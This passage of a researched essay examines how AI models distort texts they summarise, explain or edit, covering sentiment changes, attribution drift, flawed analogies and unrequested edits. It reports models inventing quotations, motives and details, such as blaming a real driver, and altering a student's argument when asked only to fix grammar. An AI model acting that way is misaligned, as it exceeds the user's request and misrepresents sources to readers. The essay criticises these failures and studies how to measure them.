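Long texts make this problem worse because they often contain both praise and criticism, but each text gets only one label. In their reply to peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues describe the Amazon sample as the 1,000 longest reviews, though the July version calls it random. Similarly, a news interview about a flood may include enough greetings and thanks to seem neutral, while an accurate summary without them seems negative.

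The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also makes mistakes. It matched customers' star ratings for 92% of 500 test reviews. If it mislabels 8% of texts, and its mistakes on a review and its summary are independent, about 15% of pairs would appear to change even if no summary altered anything. That is as high as the rates measured on reviews for three of the six models. The real share of false alarms is probably lower, because the judge will often mislabel an ambiguous review and its summary in the same way. But the test used star ratings rather than the three labels, and it included no interviews, so the judge's accuracy on interviews is unknown.

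One peer reviewer objected that a shift in tone may be reasonable editing, and that the study had no human summaries for comparison. Alessa and colleagues answered that a summary of a review should keep its writer's sentiment, which is a fair standard for reviews. They agreed that their results can't show whether people would do better. The area chair, who weighed the reviewers' reports, accepted the argument about sentiment in product reviews but not a related claim that all parts of an interview are equally valid. The chair wrote that if they were, there would be no point in summarising.

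### Do changed summaries affect what people buy?

The same reviewer complained that the study never tested whether a changed frame affects anyone's decisions, so the researchers ran an experiment. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that 70 people read either original reviews or model-written summaries of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The summary readers were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

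The published abstract says that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary. The difference is 32 percentage points, from 52% to 84%, which is an increase of about 62%. More seriously, the abstract doesn't mention that the researchers deliberately chose summaries that turned a neutral or negative review positive. Only about 4% of review summaries in the July data did that. A result from a small group of bad summaries therefore reads like a finding about summaries in general, which is the kind of overgeneralisation that Peters and Chin-Yee found in models.

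The experiment gives good reason to think that reversing a review's verdict can change what people intend to buy. But it can't separate the effect of the new verdict from the effect of reading something shorter, because it compared the summaries with full reviews rather than with accurate summaries.

Telling models to keep the sentiment had mixed results. Alessa and colleagues tried a prompt that included "Preserve the original sentiment" on three models. On interviews, all three changed the sentiment slightly less often, by 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points. On reviews, the rate fell from 34.5% to 25.5% for Phi-3 mini but rose from 14.9% to 24.0% for Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers tested 18 remedies in all, some for other faults, and none worked in every case.

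### Unsupported descriptions in a newsroom task

Sentiment labels also miss some false frames. "The senator called the app dangerous" and "The app is dangerous" are both negative, so a summary that turned the first into the second would count as unchanged. A person can catch such errors by comparing the output with its sources. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) did this in *Not Wrong, But Untrue* for a common reporting task, finding answers in a large collection of documents.

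The researchers collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They wrote five requests, ranging from a broad one for the main arguments in favour of a ban to a narrow one for particular points from named court cases. They tested ChatGPT with GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google's NotebookLM, which retrieves passages from uploaded documents and cites them. Gemini and NotebookLM each gave 15 answers, responding to every request with 10, 100 and 300 documents. ChatGPT gave only 10 because it accepted no more than 100 documents per project. One of the researchers then checked every sentence of the answers.

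| Tool | Answers | Answers with at least one error | Share | Average errors in those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10 | 4 | 40% | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 6 | 40% | 4 |
| NotebookLM | 15 | 2 | 13% | 3 |

The paper's text swaps the table's counts for ChatGPT and Gemini, but the table's order must be right because ChatGPT had only 10 answers. That order also implies 36 errors in total, which fits the paper's statement that 5 errors were 14% of the total. About two-thirds of the errors were Gemini's, although Gemini and ChatGPT had the same proportion of faulty answers.

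Hagar and colleagues had expected to sort the errors with an existing scheme that has categories for things like wrong numbers and dates, but almost all of them ended up under "miscellaneous". In most of these errors, the models had described the sources in ways that the documents didn't support, or had dropped the attribution from an opinion. They had seldom invented people, organisations or figures.

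The unsupported descriptions were often about a document's audience or purpose. A model might add that an article was "written for a general audience", or that a court filing was meant for legal practitioners. These are errors by the standards of journalism, where every claim needs a source, but not all of them are false. A newspaper article usually is written for a general audience, so saying this doesn't mislead readers. An invented motive does more harm because it gives readers a false explanation of why people acted. In one answer, ChatGPT presented a possible TikTok ban as American lawmakers' response in kind to Chinese policy, but the document it cited did not say this.

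Hagar and colleagues call the loss of attribution "attribution drift". A senator's opinion at a hearing became a plain statement about TikTok's dangers, and the worries of someone quoted in a news story became unattributed claims. Sometimes a model wrote that something "is seen as" a threat, which sounds careful but omits who holds that view. Attribution drift overlaps with the loss of hedges, since "the senator said" marks a claim as open to dispute. Without the speaker's name, a reporter also can't judge whether the speaker knows the subject or has an interest in the outcome.

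The researchers rated half of the errors as moderate, meaning clearly false but plausible, and another 14% as alarming. They don't report how many were unsupported descriptions and how many were lost attributions. They also found several fabricated quotations, so their advice that facts and entities are "likely accurate" needs an exception for quotations.

The percentages are very rough because one person checked only 40 answers, all on one topic. The researchers suggest that NotebookLM's lower rate may come from its use of citations, but it is based on 2 faulty answers out of 15 and could easily be luck. The kinds of error are more informative because the same two patterns appeared in all three tools. Hagar and colleagues recommend that reporters check who made a claim, whether the document argues for it or only mentions it, and whether the text supports any description of its purpose or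 audience. Checking names and dates would not catch these kinds of error.

### The Washington Post's podcasts

The same faults appeared in a commercial product a few months later. In December 2025 the *Washington Post* launched Your Personal Podcast, which turned the paper's published articles into scripts for AI hosts. Users chose the topics, length and hosts. Within two days, staff were complaining about mistakes, according to *Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (Tani, 2025), a report for the news site Semafor. Four people at the paper described errors ranging from mispronunciations to misattributed or invented quotations. They also described inserted commentary, such as presenting a source's words as the paper's own position. This would make the paper seem to agree with a politician it had only quoted, even if the podcast repeated the quotation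 word for word.

The paper knew about the problems before the launch. In a second report, *'Iterate through'* (2025), Tani describes an internal review of three rounds of tests, in which people rated each script as publishable or not. Between 68% and 84% failed. These figures don't measure how many scripts contained errors, because the paper had told testers to fail a script "as a precaution" whenever they were in doubt, and a script could presumably fail for reasons other than a false statement. Still, the review concluded from the results that more small changes to the prompt were unlikely to help much and might add risk. The product team recommended launching anyway, with a label warning users that the podcasts could contain errors, and a spokesperson later stressed that the product was still a test version.

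Semafor didn't publish the scripts alongside the original articles, so outsiders can't tell how often each fault occurred. The accounts of inserted commentary and invented quotations come from unnamed staff, some of whom were clearly angry about the launch. But the newspaper's head of standards called the mistakes "frustrating for all of us" in a message to colleagues, and the newspaper's own review supports the staff's general view of the scripts.

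Attribution also changes when an AI-generated summary of someone's views is presented as a quotation. *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026), a list in the trade publication Press Gazette, reports that the *New York Times* published such a summary as a quotation from the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre. The summary may have been fair, but he had never said those words.

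## Analogies that mislead

Models often use analogies when a user wants a simple explanation. In spring 2024, students on a physics course asked tools such as ChatGPT to explain a graph of the energy between two atoms in words for second graders, who are about seven. *Examining Student and AI Generated Personalized Analogies in Introductory Physics* (Sirnoorkar, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 96% of the 839 AI explanations contained an analogy, compared with about 39% of the explanations the students wrote themselves for the same audience. The assignment didn't ask for analogies in either case, though some students may have suggested them in their prompts.

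As the made-up comparison of drug A to a boiler showed, an analogy can mislead without containing a false sentence.

### What an analogy asserts

The psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, describes an analogy as an assertion that relations from one domain also hold in another. Her main example is "The hydrogen atom is like our solar system". A reader first pairs the objects, the nucleus with the sun and the electron with a planet. The reader then drops the properties of single objects, such as the sun's yellow colour, and keeps relations between objects, such as the planet's movement around the sun. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are objects in the familiar domain, $t_1$ and $t_2$ are their counterparts in the unfamiliar one, and $R$ is a relation, the reader infers

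$$R(b_1, b_2) \;\rightarrow\; R(t_1, t_2)$$

Not every relation carries over. The sun is hotter than the planets, but few people would take the analogy to be about temperature. Gentner explains this by a preference for relations that form a connected system. Distance, attraction, mass and orbit all depend on one another through the law of gravity, and heat plays no part in it. The electrical force in an atom follows a law of the same form:

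$$F_{\text{gravity}} = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{R^2} \qquad\qquad F_{\text{electric}} = k\,\frac{q_1 q_2}{R^2}$$

Here $m$ is mass, $q$ is electric charge, $R$ is distance, and $G$ and $k$ are constants. The match makes the analogy a good one, but it isn't complete. Masses are always positive, so gravity only attracts, whereas charges can be positive or negative, and two electrons repel each other because they have the same charge. A student who knows that planets attract one another may conclude from the analogy that electrons do too. Sirnoorkar and colleagues use this mistake to illustrate the risk of analogies.

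| In the solar system | In the atom | False conclusion a reader may draw |
|---|---|---|
| The sun attracts the planets. | Holds: the nucleus attracts the electrons. | Gravity holds the atom together. |
| The sun is more massive than a planet. | Holds: the nucleus is more massive than an electron. | None. |
| The planets revolve around the sun. | Holds only in early models of the atom. | An electron follows a fixed path. |
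| The planets attract one another. | Fails: electrons repel one another. | Electrons attract one another. |
| The sun is hotter than the planets. | Fails: the comparison has no counterpart. | The nucleus is hot. |

An analogy about atoms can be false, even though nobody takes it literally and any two things are alike in some way. It commits its writer to particular relations, each of which is true or false of atoms. Gentner separates what an analogy conveys from whether to accept it. The rules for interpreting an analogy are the same whether the result is right or wrong. In *Analogy*, a later summary of the field, Gentner (2025) adds that a person has to check the inferences against what they already know about the unfamiliar domain. Someone who needs the analogy usually doesn't know enough to do that.

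An analogy can also leave out a relation that the explanation depends on. One of the AI explanations for second graders compared the two atoms to friends playing tug-of-war, who find "the perfect spot" where they are happy to stay. Atoms settle at a certain distance because they attract each other when far apart and repel each other when too close. Nothing in a tug-of-war pushes the players apart, so a child could learn that there is a best distance without learning why. Sirnoorkar and colleagues didn't rate the accuracy of the AI's analogies, so their 96% measures only how common analogies were.

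### GPT-4o's analogies for school science

In *Unlocking Scientific Concepts*, Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) counted errors in analogies written by GPT-4o. They had it write three analogies for each of ten concepts from Chinese high-school textbooks, five in physics and five in biology. The prompt included the textbook passage and three rules from education research, such as using objects that students know well. Three of the researchers annotated the 30 analogies, with high agreement, and found 16 free of error.

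They next added four rules to the prompt, aimed at the errors they had seen, and generated 30 more analogies. Finally, GPT-4o chose the best of three candidates for each concept. The table shows the percentage of analogies with each type of error, and some had more than one type.

| | First prompt (30) | Revised prompt (30) | GPT-4o's choice (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Analogy object paradox*: the familiar objects behave in ways that defy physics or common sense | 27 | 33 | 30 |
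| *Inappropriate analogy*: the comparison doesn't match the concept | 23 | 23 | 20 |
| *Object confusion*: one object plays different roles at different points | 23 | 17 | 20 |
| *Logical contradiction*: the text contradicts itself | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Free of error** | **53** | **53** | **60** |

The new rules didn't change the total, even though one told the model not to force similarities that don't exist. Shao and colleagues say that letting the model choose improved accuracy, but the improvement is tiny. Random picks from the revised set would have given five or six correct analogies out of ten, and GPT-4o's picks gave six.

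Only the second type, about 7 of the first 30 analogies, clearly misrepresents the concept, so these figures do not show that nearly half of the analogies taught false science. A story with impossible objects is a poor teaching aid, but it may still have the right relations.

The subject affected the analogies' accuracy more than the prompt did. All five of GPT-4o's chosen biology analogies were correct. Of the five for physics, three were wrong, one was sound but relied on imaginary objects, and one was an ordinary example rather than an analogy. Shao and colleagues suggest that physics concepts often rest on formulas and have no everyday counterpart, so the model produces a strained comparison. That seems plausible, but five concepts per subject are too few to establish it.

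### What students learned from the analogies

The researchers then tested 49 first-year students on four concepts they hadn't yet studied, with five multiple-choice questions on each. Everyone had the textbook explanations, and a randomly chosen half also had GPT-4o's analogies, printed before the textbook text. Three of the analogies were correct, and the researchers deliberately included a bad one for nuclear fission and fusion. After they excluded five incomplete papers, 22 students remained in each group.

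The group with analogies did better in biology ($p = 0.042$), and on three of the ten biology questions its share of right answers was more than 25 percentage points higher. In interviews, students said the biology explanations were long and the analogies gave them an overview. The physics explanations were short enough to follow without help, and physics scores did not clearly differ. On fission and fusion, the group with the bad analogy did no better on any of the five questions, though some students had noticed the analogy was wrong.

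Students' confidence rose in both subjects but had little connection to accuracy. The analogy for wave-particle duality (the idea that light and matter behave as both waves and particles) made students significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate. Within each group and concept, the correlation between confidence and accuracy never exceeded 0.2.

A correct analogy can still mislead if it leaves out a step. According to the textbook, antigen-presenting cells such as B cells recognise antigens, the foreign substances that set off an immune response, and plasma cells release the antibodies that eliminate them. GPT-4o's analogy included the plasma cells but left out the recognition step. On the fourth question, which was about the immune system, the share of right answers was 27 percentage points lower in the group with the analogy, a difference of about six students. The wrong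 answers in that group suggest that some students thought plasma cells recognise antigens. The textbook passage was on the same sheet, but two of the four students interviewed from this group said they read the analogy first and didn't go back to the textbook if the answer seemed clear.

This explanation fits the answers well, but it comes from a few interviews and one question. The study compared the groups overall, by subject, by concept and by question, for both accuracy and confidence. That makes more than 50 comparisons, and the paper mentions no correction for their number. With a threshold of 0.05, two or three would come out significant by chance even if analogies had no effect. The biology result wouldn't be significant even after a standard correction for only three comparisons (the overall score and the two subjects), which would require a $p$ below about 0.017. All the students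 also came from one school. The rise in confidence is better supported, since it appeared in both subjects.

### Errors in newer models' analogies

No study seems to have repeated this count on models from 2026. The closest is *Flawed but Memorable* (Bernstein and Sibia, 2026), a small interview study that gives no error rate. It used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to explain two programming ideas through students' own hobbies. One was the linked list, a chain of items in which each points to the next and the last points to nothing. The other was recursion, in which a function solves a problem by calling itself on smaller versions of it until one is simple enough to answer directly.

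Ten students who had already learned about linked lists and recursion looked for faults in analogies for them. One, a fan of the manga *One Piece*, objected to comparing a linked list to the islands on the characters' sea route because the route returns to its first island, which makes it a circular list instead. The same student rejected a badminton rally as an analogy for recursion because a rally doesn't get smaller with each shot, and suggested golf, where each stroke covers less distance. Another student objected that in video-editing software the playhead keeps track of what comes next, whereas in the analogy the clips did.

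These errors would be hard to find for anyone who didn't know both the hobby and the programming. Bernstein and Sibia call this kind of checking "two-sided" auditing, because a student must understand the concept to know which relations the analogy needs and know the hobby well enough to check that those relations hold there. A beginner knows only the hobby. The flaws didn't make the analogies less memorable. The student who spotted the circular route also said that the comparison might shape how they think about linked lists in future. The examples don't show how often the models make such errors, because the researchers picked the clearest of several outputs for each topic without selecting for accuracy.

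Barakat and Kochmar (2026), in *Teaching Through Analogies*, tested 12 models, most of them from 2025, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate their analogies from 1 to 3. The average was 2.46 for whether the comparison made intuitive sense, but only 1.84 for whether its parts corresponded. One would expect this gap if models find attractive comparisons more easily than accurate ones. In a separate test, scored without a judge's opinion, models had to pair the parts of two systems given in random order, such as nucleus and electrons with sun and planets. The best model, Grok-4-Fast, paired every part correctly in 78% of cases. In an earlier study, GPT-4 managed 62% and people 86%. Models have evidently improved at recognising the correspondences in a good analogy, which is easier than inventing one.

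Computing teachers have rated AI analogies more favourably, even those from an old model. In *ANVIL*, Noviello, Birillo and Migut (2026) had 11 educators rate GPT-4o's analogies for nine topics, and most received 3 or 4 out of 4. An automatic judge then passed 92% of a larger set of 50 for the strength of their mappings. In the school study by Shao and colleagues, the same model got only 53% of its analogies right. Part of the difference is probably due to the subjects and the prompt, which in *ANVIL* required a counterpart for every property in the concept's definition. The standards also differed. A single error made an analogy fail in the school study, whereas *ANVIL*'s automatic judge averaged its scores across properties, so an analogy with one misleading correspondence among several good ones could pass. Properties that the analogy left out lowered a separate coverage score but didn't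 affect the mapping score.

### Can an automatic judge find the errors?

If a model could rate analogies as well as an expert, a system could discard the bad ones before anyone read them. Four studies from 2026 compare a model's judgments of analogies with people's. Two are discussed above. Of the other two, *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) had laypeople rate the quality of analogies for 30 concepts, and *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) asked people which of two analogies for a scientific idea had the deeper structure.

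| Study | Judge | People | What they rated | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barakat and Kochmar | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 graduate students | Soundness of the mapping | Average correlation 0.34 |
| Noviello and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 11 computing educators | Strength of the mapping | 0.67 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
| *From Geometry to Behavior* | Qwen-72B | 15 laypeople | Overall quality | Correlation 0.66 |
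| *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* | A language model | Annotators | Depth of the structure | Same choice in 60% of pairs |

Only the educators were experts in the subject. They were compared with GPT-5.2 on just nine real analogies, nearly all of which they liked, and three that the researchers had made bad on purpose. Their agreement with the model looks good, and it rose to 0.81 when the researchers reduced the scale to acceptable or not, but telling a deliberately bad analogy from a decent one is easier than noticing that a sea route is circular.

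The judges agreed with people least on questions specifically about structure, which matters most for whether an analogy is true. People don't agree well on this either. Agreement among the seven graduate students on the soundness of mappings was 0.34, and in the study of scientific ideas the annotators agreed slightly less than chance would predict. Claude did better at ranking alternatives, and its rankings agreed moderately or well with those of most of the students. Such a judge may be useful for choosing among several candidates, though even the best candidate can be wrong.

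### Teachers and the case for analogies

Nobody concludes from these errors that explanations should avoid analogies. After their test, Shao and colleagues ran a week-long classroom study in which a physics teacher and a biology teacher each taught two classes of 25 students. Each teacher was free to use GPT-4o's analogies in one class and taught the other as usual.

The physics teacher used two of the four analogies offered and the biology teacher used four of nine, and they edited three of the six they used. The biology teacher kept a comparison of antibodies to security guards but changed it so that the guards captured intruders instead of eliminating them, because real guards capture people. The same teacher dropped a comparison of proteins that speed up reactions to a high-speed lift. A lift carries things, and the class was about to hear proteins that transport substances compared to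 a conveyor belt. Neither analogy was wrong on its own, but using both would have confused speeding up reactions with transporting substances. GPT-4o also compared the reaction that joins amino acids to mixing building materials. The teacher thought this missed the point, but it prompted a better analogy of knocking down the walls between classrooms, in which each wall stands for a water molecule that the reaction removes.

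Both teachers reported better attention and homework in the class taught with analogies. In physics, that class scored nearly 20% higher on ten questions. The teacher thought this was mostly because the other class confused average with instantaneous velocity. The evidence is encouraging but weak, because the teachers knew which class had the analogies and the study can't separate the effect of the analogies from that of extra preparation.

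Other evidence for AI analogies has similar limits. In *Learning in Context* (2025), students who studied AI-personalised material scored higher on a knowledge test than those who studied standard material. Many mentioned the analogies in the personalised material, but it also differed from the standard version in other ways. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) notes that students in surveys generally find AI analogies accurate and useful, but this measures their perceptions rather than their learning.

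Human analogies also have flaws. Bernstein and Sibia point out that programming courses often describe a variable as a box, which wrongly suggests that it can hold several values at once. They also describe a 2016 experiment by Yingjun Cao, Leo Porter and Daniel Zingaro in which an instructor's analogies produced a significant short-term gain for only one topic, recursion, and the gain had disappeared by later exams. Model-written analogies may well be no worse than many that students already hear. However, someone reading a rewritten text alone has no teacher to notice and correct a misunderstanding.

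### Limiting an analogy, or stating where it fails

The physics teacher blamed the bad fission analogy on trying to cover the whole concept. He said falling dominoes illustrate a chain reaction well, but the conversion of mass into energy has no everyday equivalent, so an analogy that has to include both will be partly wrong. The biology teacher gave similar advice, and for the classroom trial the researchers had GPT-4o write some analogies for a single aspect of a concept. Shao and colleagues think this restriction can produce correct and engaging analogies, though superficial ones for very abstract ideas. They didn't compare error rates with and without it, and the teachers' selection and editing could explain why the classroom analogies worked.

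Narrowing an analogy removes false correspondences but leaves out more of the concept, and an omission seems to have misled students about plasma cells. A narrow analogy is therefore safest when the text makes clear which part of the concept it covers and the reader still reads the rest of the text. Readers might be more likely to read the literal explanation if it came before the analogy, since some students stopped once the analogy seemed to answer the question, but the study tested only one order.

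A more direct remedy is to state where the comparison fails. The sentence "The nucleus attracts electrons much as the sun attracts planets, but electrons repel one another" prevents one of the false conclusions in the table. It also states the relation explicitly, so anyone checking the rewrite claim by claim can check it. The biology teacher accepted a teaching method that includes pointing out the differences, while the physics teacher preferred not to raise them when first introducing a concept. Shao and colleagues recommend exercises that reveal an analogy's limits and send students back to the textbook. Bernstein and Sibia suggest having students find and repair the flaws, and the biology teacher had already saved some bad analogies for that purpose.

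None of these studies tested whether stating an analogy's limits reduces false conclusions. A stated limit can cover only the mismatches its writer has noticed, and a model that missed the circular sea route while writing the analogy could easily miss it again in the caveat. Some mismatches also come from how the analogy is presented. Noviello and colleagues animated their analogies, and one animation showed a stack as a pile of pancakes. A stack stores data so that a program can reach only the top item. The comparison is sound, but teachers noticed that the animation showed the whole pile at once, which made this restriction less obvious.

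## Changes that go beyond the request

An addition is unrequested if the user's instruction neither asked for it nor needed it, whether or not it is true. For example, an analogy is unrequested in a reply to "fix the grammar", even if it is perfect, but not in a reply to "explain this to a child", even if it misleads. A lawyer said that Copilot inserted two citations into his brief, both unrequested and false. If the citations had been to real decisions, they would still have been unrequested, and he would still have filed a brief citing cases he hadn't read.

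### What an instruction permits

To apply the definition, a reviewer can take each piece of new material and ask whether the instruction called for material of that kind, and whether the model could have done the task without it. A made-up notice shows how much the answers depend on the instruction:

> The clinic close at noon on Friday. Patients needs a referral letter.

Suppose a model corrects the two verbs and extends the second sentence: "Patients need a referral letter, a note from their own doctor, so that staff can confirm the appointment." The extension adds a definition of a referral letter and a reason patients need one.

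| Instruction | The definition | The reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Fix the grammar" | Unrequested | Unrequested |
| "Make this clearer" | Permitted if some patients won't know the term | Unrequested, since the sentence is clear without it |
| "Improve this" | Probably permitted | Doubtful |
| "Add context" | Requested | Requested, but invented |

Even "fix the grammar" can require a choice about meaning. "The clinic close" could become "closes", "closed" or "will close", which are all correct but mean different things. The model has to choose one, so the choice is part of the task, though it may be wrong. Changing "Friday" to "Fridays" goes beyond the request, because the grammar doesn't require it and it turns one early closing into a weekly one.

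The right response to "make this clearer" depends on who will read the text and why it is unclear. In a clinic's notice, for example, a definition helps new patients but wastes regular patients' time. A model can explain a difficult word, but it would have to guess at a missing fact that only the writer can supply, such as whether the clinic closes early every Friday.

The definition works worst for "improve this", because almost any addition could count as an improvement. A sensible default is to assume the writer wants the same content in better form, since people who want new content can usually ask for it. But a student with half an essay may well want the missing counterargument, and good editors could disagree about whether to add it.

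When the user asks an AI to "add context", almost all new material is requested, so what matters is whether it is true. The invented reason is the kind of material the user asked for. The instruction still doesn't permit changes to the existing text, such as replacing "need" with "should bring". The same two questions also show whether deletions and alterations go beyond the request.

### When users want more than they say

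One objection to this definition is that people rarely spell out everything they want. Someone who asks a model to fix the grammar in an invitation to an event on 31 June would want to know that June has only 30 days, but a model that fixed only the grammar would leave the mistake in.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants Claude to have, and is used in Claude's training. It says Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so offering only one could be too literal. A user who wants better flow in an essay probably doesn't want radical changes, so editing the substance would be too liberal. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. It should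 ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants.

Askell and colleagues apply the rule about bugs to code, but it suits writing just as well. A model can leave "31 June" in the invitation and mention the problem underneath, so the user gets the warning and the text they paste into an email contains nothing new. This answers most of the objection, because users can want to know about a problem without wanting a model to rewrite the text around it. But some users would rather have an obvious slip corrected without discussion, and a list of remarks under every paragraph would soon become a nuisance.

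OpenAI's Model Spec gives its models similar but more general guidance. The first version's defaults included "Be as helpful as possible without overstepping" and asking clarifying questions when necessary (OpenAI, *Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024). The October 2025 version distinguishes misunderstanding a task from making mistakes while carrying it out (OpenAI, 2025). A model should avoid misunderstandings by considering which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and asking questions where appropriate, and avoid mistakes by trying to get facts right, express uncertainty and stay within bounds. In a rewriting task, many unrequested additions would come from misunderstanding the task, and many false ones from mistakes in carrying it out.

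OpenAI's later explanation, *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), also covers instructions that leave out details. OpenAI expects a model working on its own to fill in those details while carefully controlling side effects. This is useful when the model is building a website and nobody has chosen a font, but in a rewrite the same behavior could change "Friday" to "Fridays".

These documents set out what the companies want, which may differ from what their models do. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

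### Editing essays from before ChatGPT

A good test of whether AI edits go beyond the request needs texts that people wrote without AI and a record of how they revised them. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays that university students wrote in 2021. Each student wrote a newspaper-style opinion piece for or against self-driving cars, received comments from a human expert, and revised the draft.

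The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of Claude Haiku that the paper labels 3.5 in some places and 4.5 in others. They asked the models for five kinds of edit.

| Name of the edit | What the prompt asked for | New content it permits |
|---|---|---|
| General | Revise the essay | Unclear, as with "improve this" |
| Minimal | Rewrite the essay at a similar length | Unclear |
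| Grammar | Revise the essay for grammar | None |
| Completion | Finish an essay from its first paragraph | Nearly all of the essay |
| Expansion | Add detail and depth to the ideas | A great deal |

The name "minimal edits" is misleading. The paper describes these edits as making "only necessary corrections", but the prompt in its appendix includes the instruction to "rewrite this essay", which invites changes to every sentence. Large changes under this heading therefore show that the models followed the prompt. Only the grammar prompt clearly rules out new content.

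In one grammar edit, Claude Haiku changed a student's argument about self-driving cars. The student had concluded that gradually adding the cars to the roads would cause "lingering tension", and that perhaps America was not ready for them because the perks did not outweigh the cons. Haiku added that the tension would last "until production costs are reduced", though the student's paragraph doesn't mention production costs. It also swapped the comparison, saying that the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits. That is a reason to adopt the cars, yet Haiku's version still concludes that America isn't ready. Finally, Haiku removed "perhaps", which made the conclusion more certain.

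The paper prints only that paragraph of the essay. If the rest of the essay or the expert's comments mentioned costs, Haiku moved a point rather than inventing one, but that would not explain the reversal.

GPT-5 mini also invented details in its versions of a student essay that opens with a real accident. On the night of a roommate's 21st birthday, some of the roommate's friends skidded into a tree on their way to meet the rest of the party. The only cause the student gives is a "windy and slippery road", though the next paragraph lists tiredness, distraction and alcohol among the things that affect drivers in general.

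- In the general edit, the road is "icy", and the crash resulted partly from "impaired driving judgment" and a lapse of attention.
- In the minimal edit, the accident "has haunted me".
- In the expansion, the writer remembers "how ordinary that trip felt", with people laughing and in a rush. This puts the student in the car, when the draft has the student waiting for it to arrive.
- In the grammar edit, the accident stays as it was, but the essay gains a closing sentence about new risks and uncertainties that "give me pause".

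The request for expansion called for details that only someone who had been in the car could supply, so the model could meet it only by making them up. The claim about impaired judgment is worse, because it blames a real driver for an accident that seriously injured people. The sentence added in the grammar edit does little harm, since the student had already expressed similar doubts, but it is clearly an unrequested addition, because correcting grammar can't require a new ending.

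Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models often change what a writer is arguing, and that in these essays the changes tend to favour self-driving cars. The accident essay is an example. The student's draft weighs both sides and ends by being "wary" of the cars. The student's own revision opposes making them popular and adds two arguments, about lost jobs and inattentive passengers. GPT-5 mini's general edit instead supports continued development and careful adoption, though the writer still declines to buy one. The student was entitled to change the argument, but in an opinion piece a new conclusion from the model misreports what the student thinks, even if it is a reasonable view of cars.

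The paper supports the general claim with examples. It measures how much each of the 86 essays changed, but it doesn't report how many of the edited essays reached a different conclusion or how many contained an invented fact.

### Why a shift in embeddings isn't a measure of falsehood

To measure movement, Abdulhai and colleagues turned each essay into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content near one another. They then reduced each list to two numbers so that they could plot it. If $e(x)$ is the embedding of a text, $D_1$ the draft, $D_2$ the revision and $P$ the reduction to two dimensions, each essay gives an arrow

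$$P\,e(D_2) - P\,e(D_1)$$

On the plot, the arrows for the students' revisions were short and pointed in many directions. The arrows for the models' general revisions were longer and mostly pointed the same way, and the revised essays ended up in a region where no student's essay lay. This is good evidence that the models changed the essays more than the students did and made them more alike.

A large shift in an essay's embedding isn't evidence that the essay became false, because the calculation doesn't measure truth. Adding a correct definition moves the embedding, and so does making the style more formal. In general edits, the models changed the style a great deal, cutting pronouns by 40% to 60% and using at least 57% more adjectives. Removing the word "not" from a long essay can reverse a central claim, but the embedding may hardly move because so little of the text has changed.

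The size of the shift also depended on what the researchers had asked for. With the expert comments included, "minimal" edits produced an average shift of 0.23 to 0.31, depending on the model, close to the 0.20 to 0.38 for expansions. A shift of that size makes sense for a prompt that asked for a rewrite.

For grammar edits, the expert's comments made a large difference. In a test with a second embedding model, GPT-5 mini's grammar edits moved the essays by 0.042 on average with the comments and by 0.013 without them. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 0.033 and 0.012. The comments dealt with claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so the model was told to fix the grammar but also received a page of advice on improving the argument. Following some of that advice isn't clearly overstepping. The paper's best-known finding, that models alter the meaning even when asked only to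 fix grammar, comes from this mixed condition. The results without comments, where the shifts were small, are closer to what an ordinary user would see.

The students' revisions are also an imperfect standard. They show what the students chose to do with the feedback, and a student who changed little may have been satisfied with the draft or tired of it. Still, a user who asks for edits presumably wants something closer to their own second draft than to an essay arguing the other side.

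### One hundred writers with and without a model

The same paper also reports a study in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini to use however they liked, and the other 45 wrote alone. The researchers classed 28 of the 55 as light users, because a model had generated less than 40% of their text, and the other 27 as heavy users.

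GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among those who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so a rise from 30% to about 51% would be that large. The abstract states that heavy use "led to" the increase, but the design doesn't establish that. Access to the model was assigned at random, but participants chose how much to use it. People without a strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let a model write the essay, and their essays might have been neutral anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, though including the light users would probably make any effect look smaller.

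Writers had also asked for some of the neutrality. One heavy user requested an objective paragraph, then a subjective one, then one that did justice to both, and the resulting essay takes no side. The model added plenty to that essay, but the user had asked for the balance.

In the survey, heavy users felt their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote alone did, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays. This suggests that a writer may notice an essay no longer sounds like them and still hand it in.

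### Twenty edits in a row

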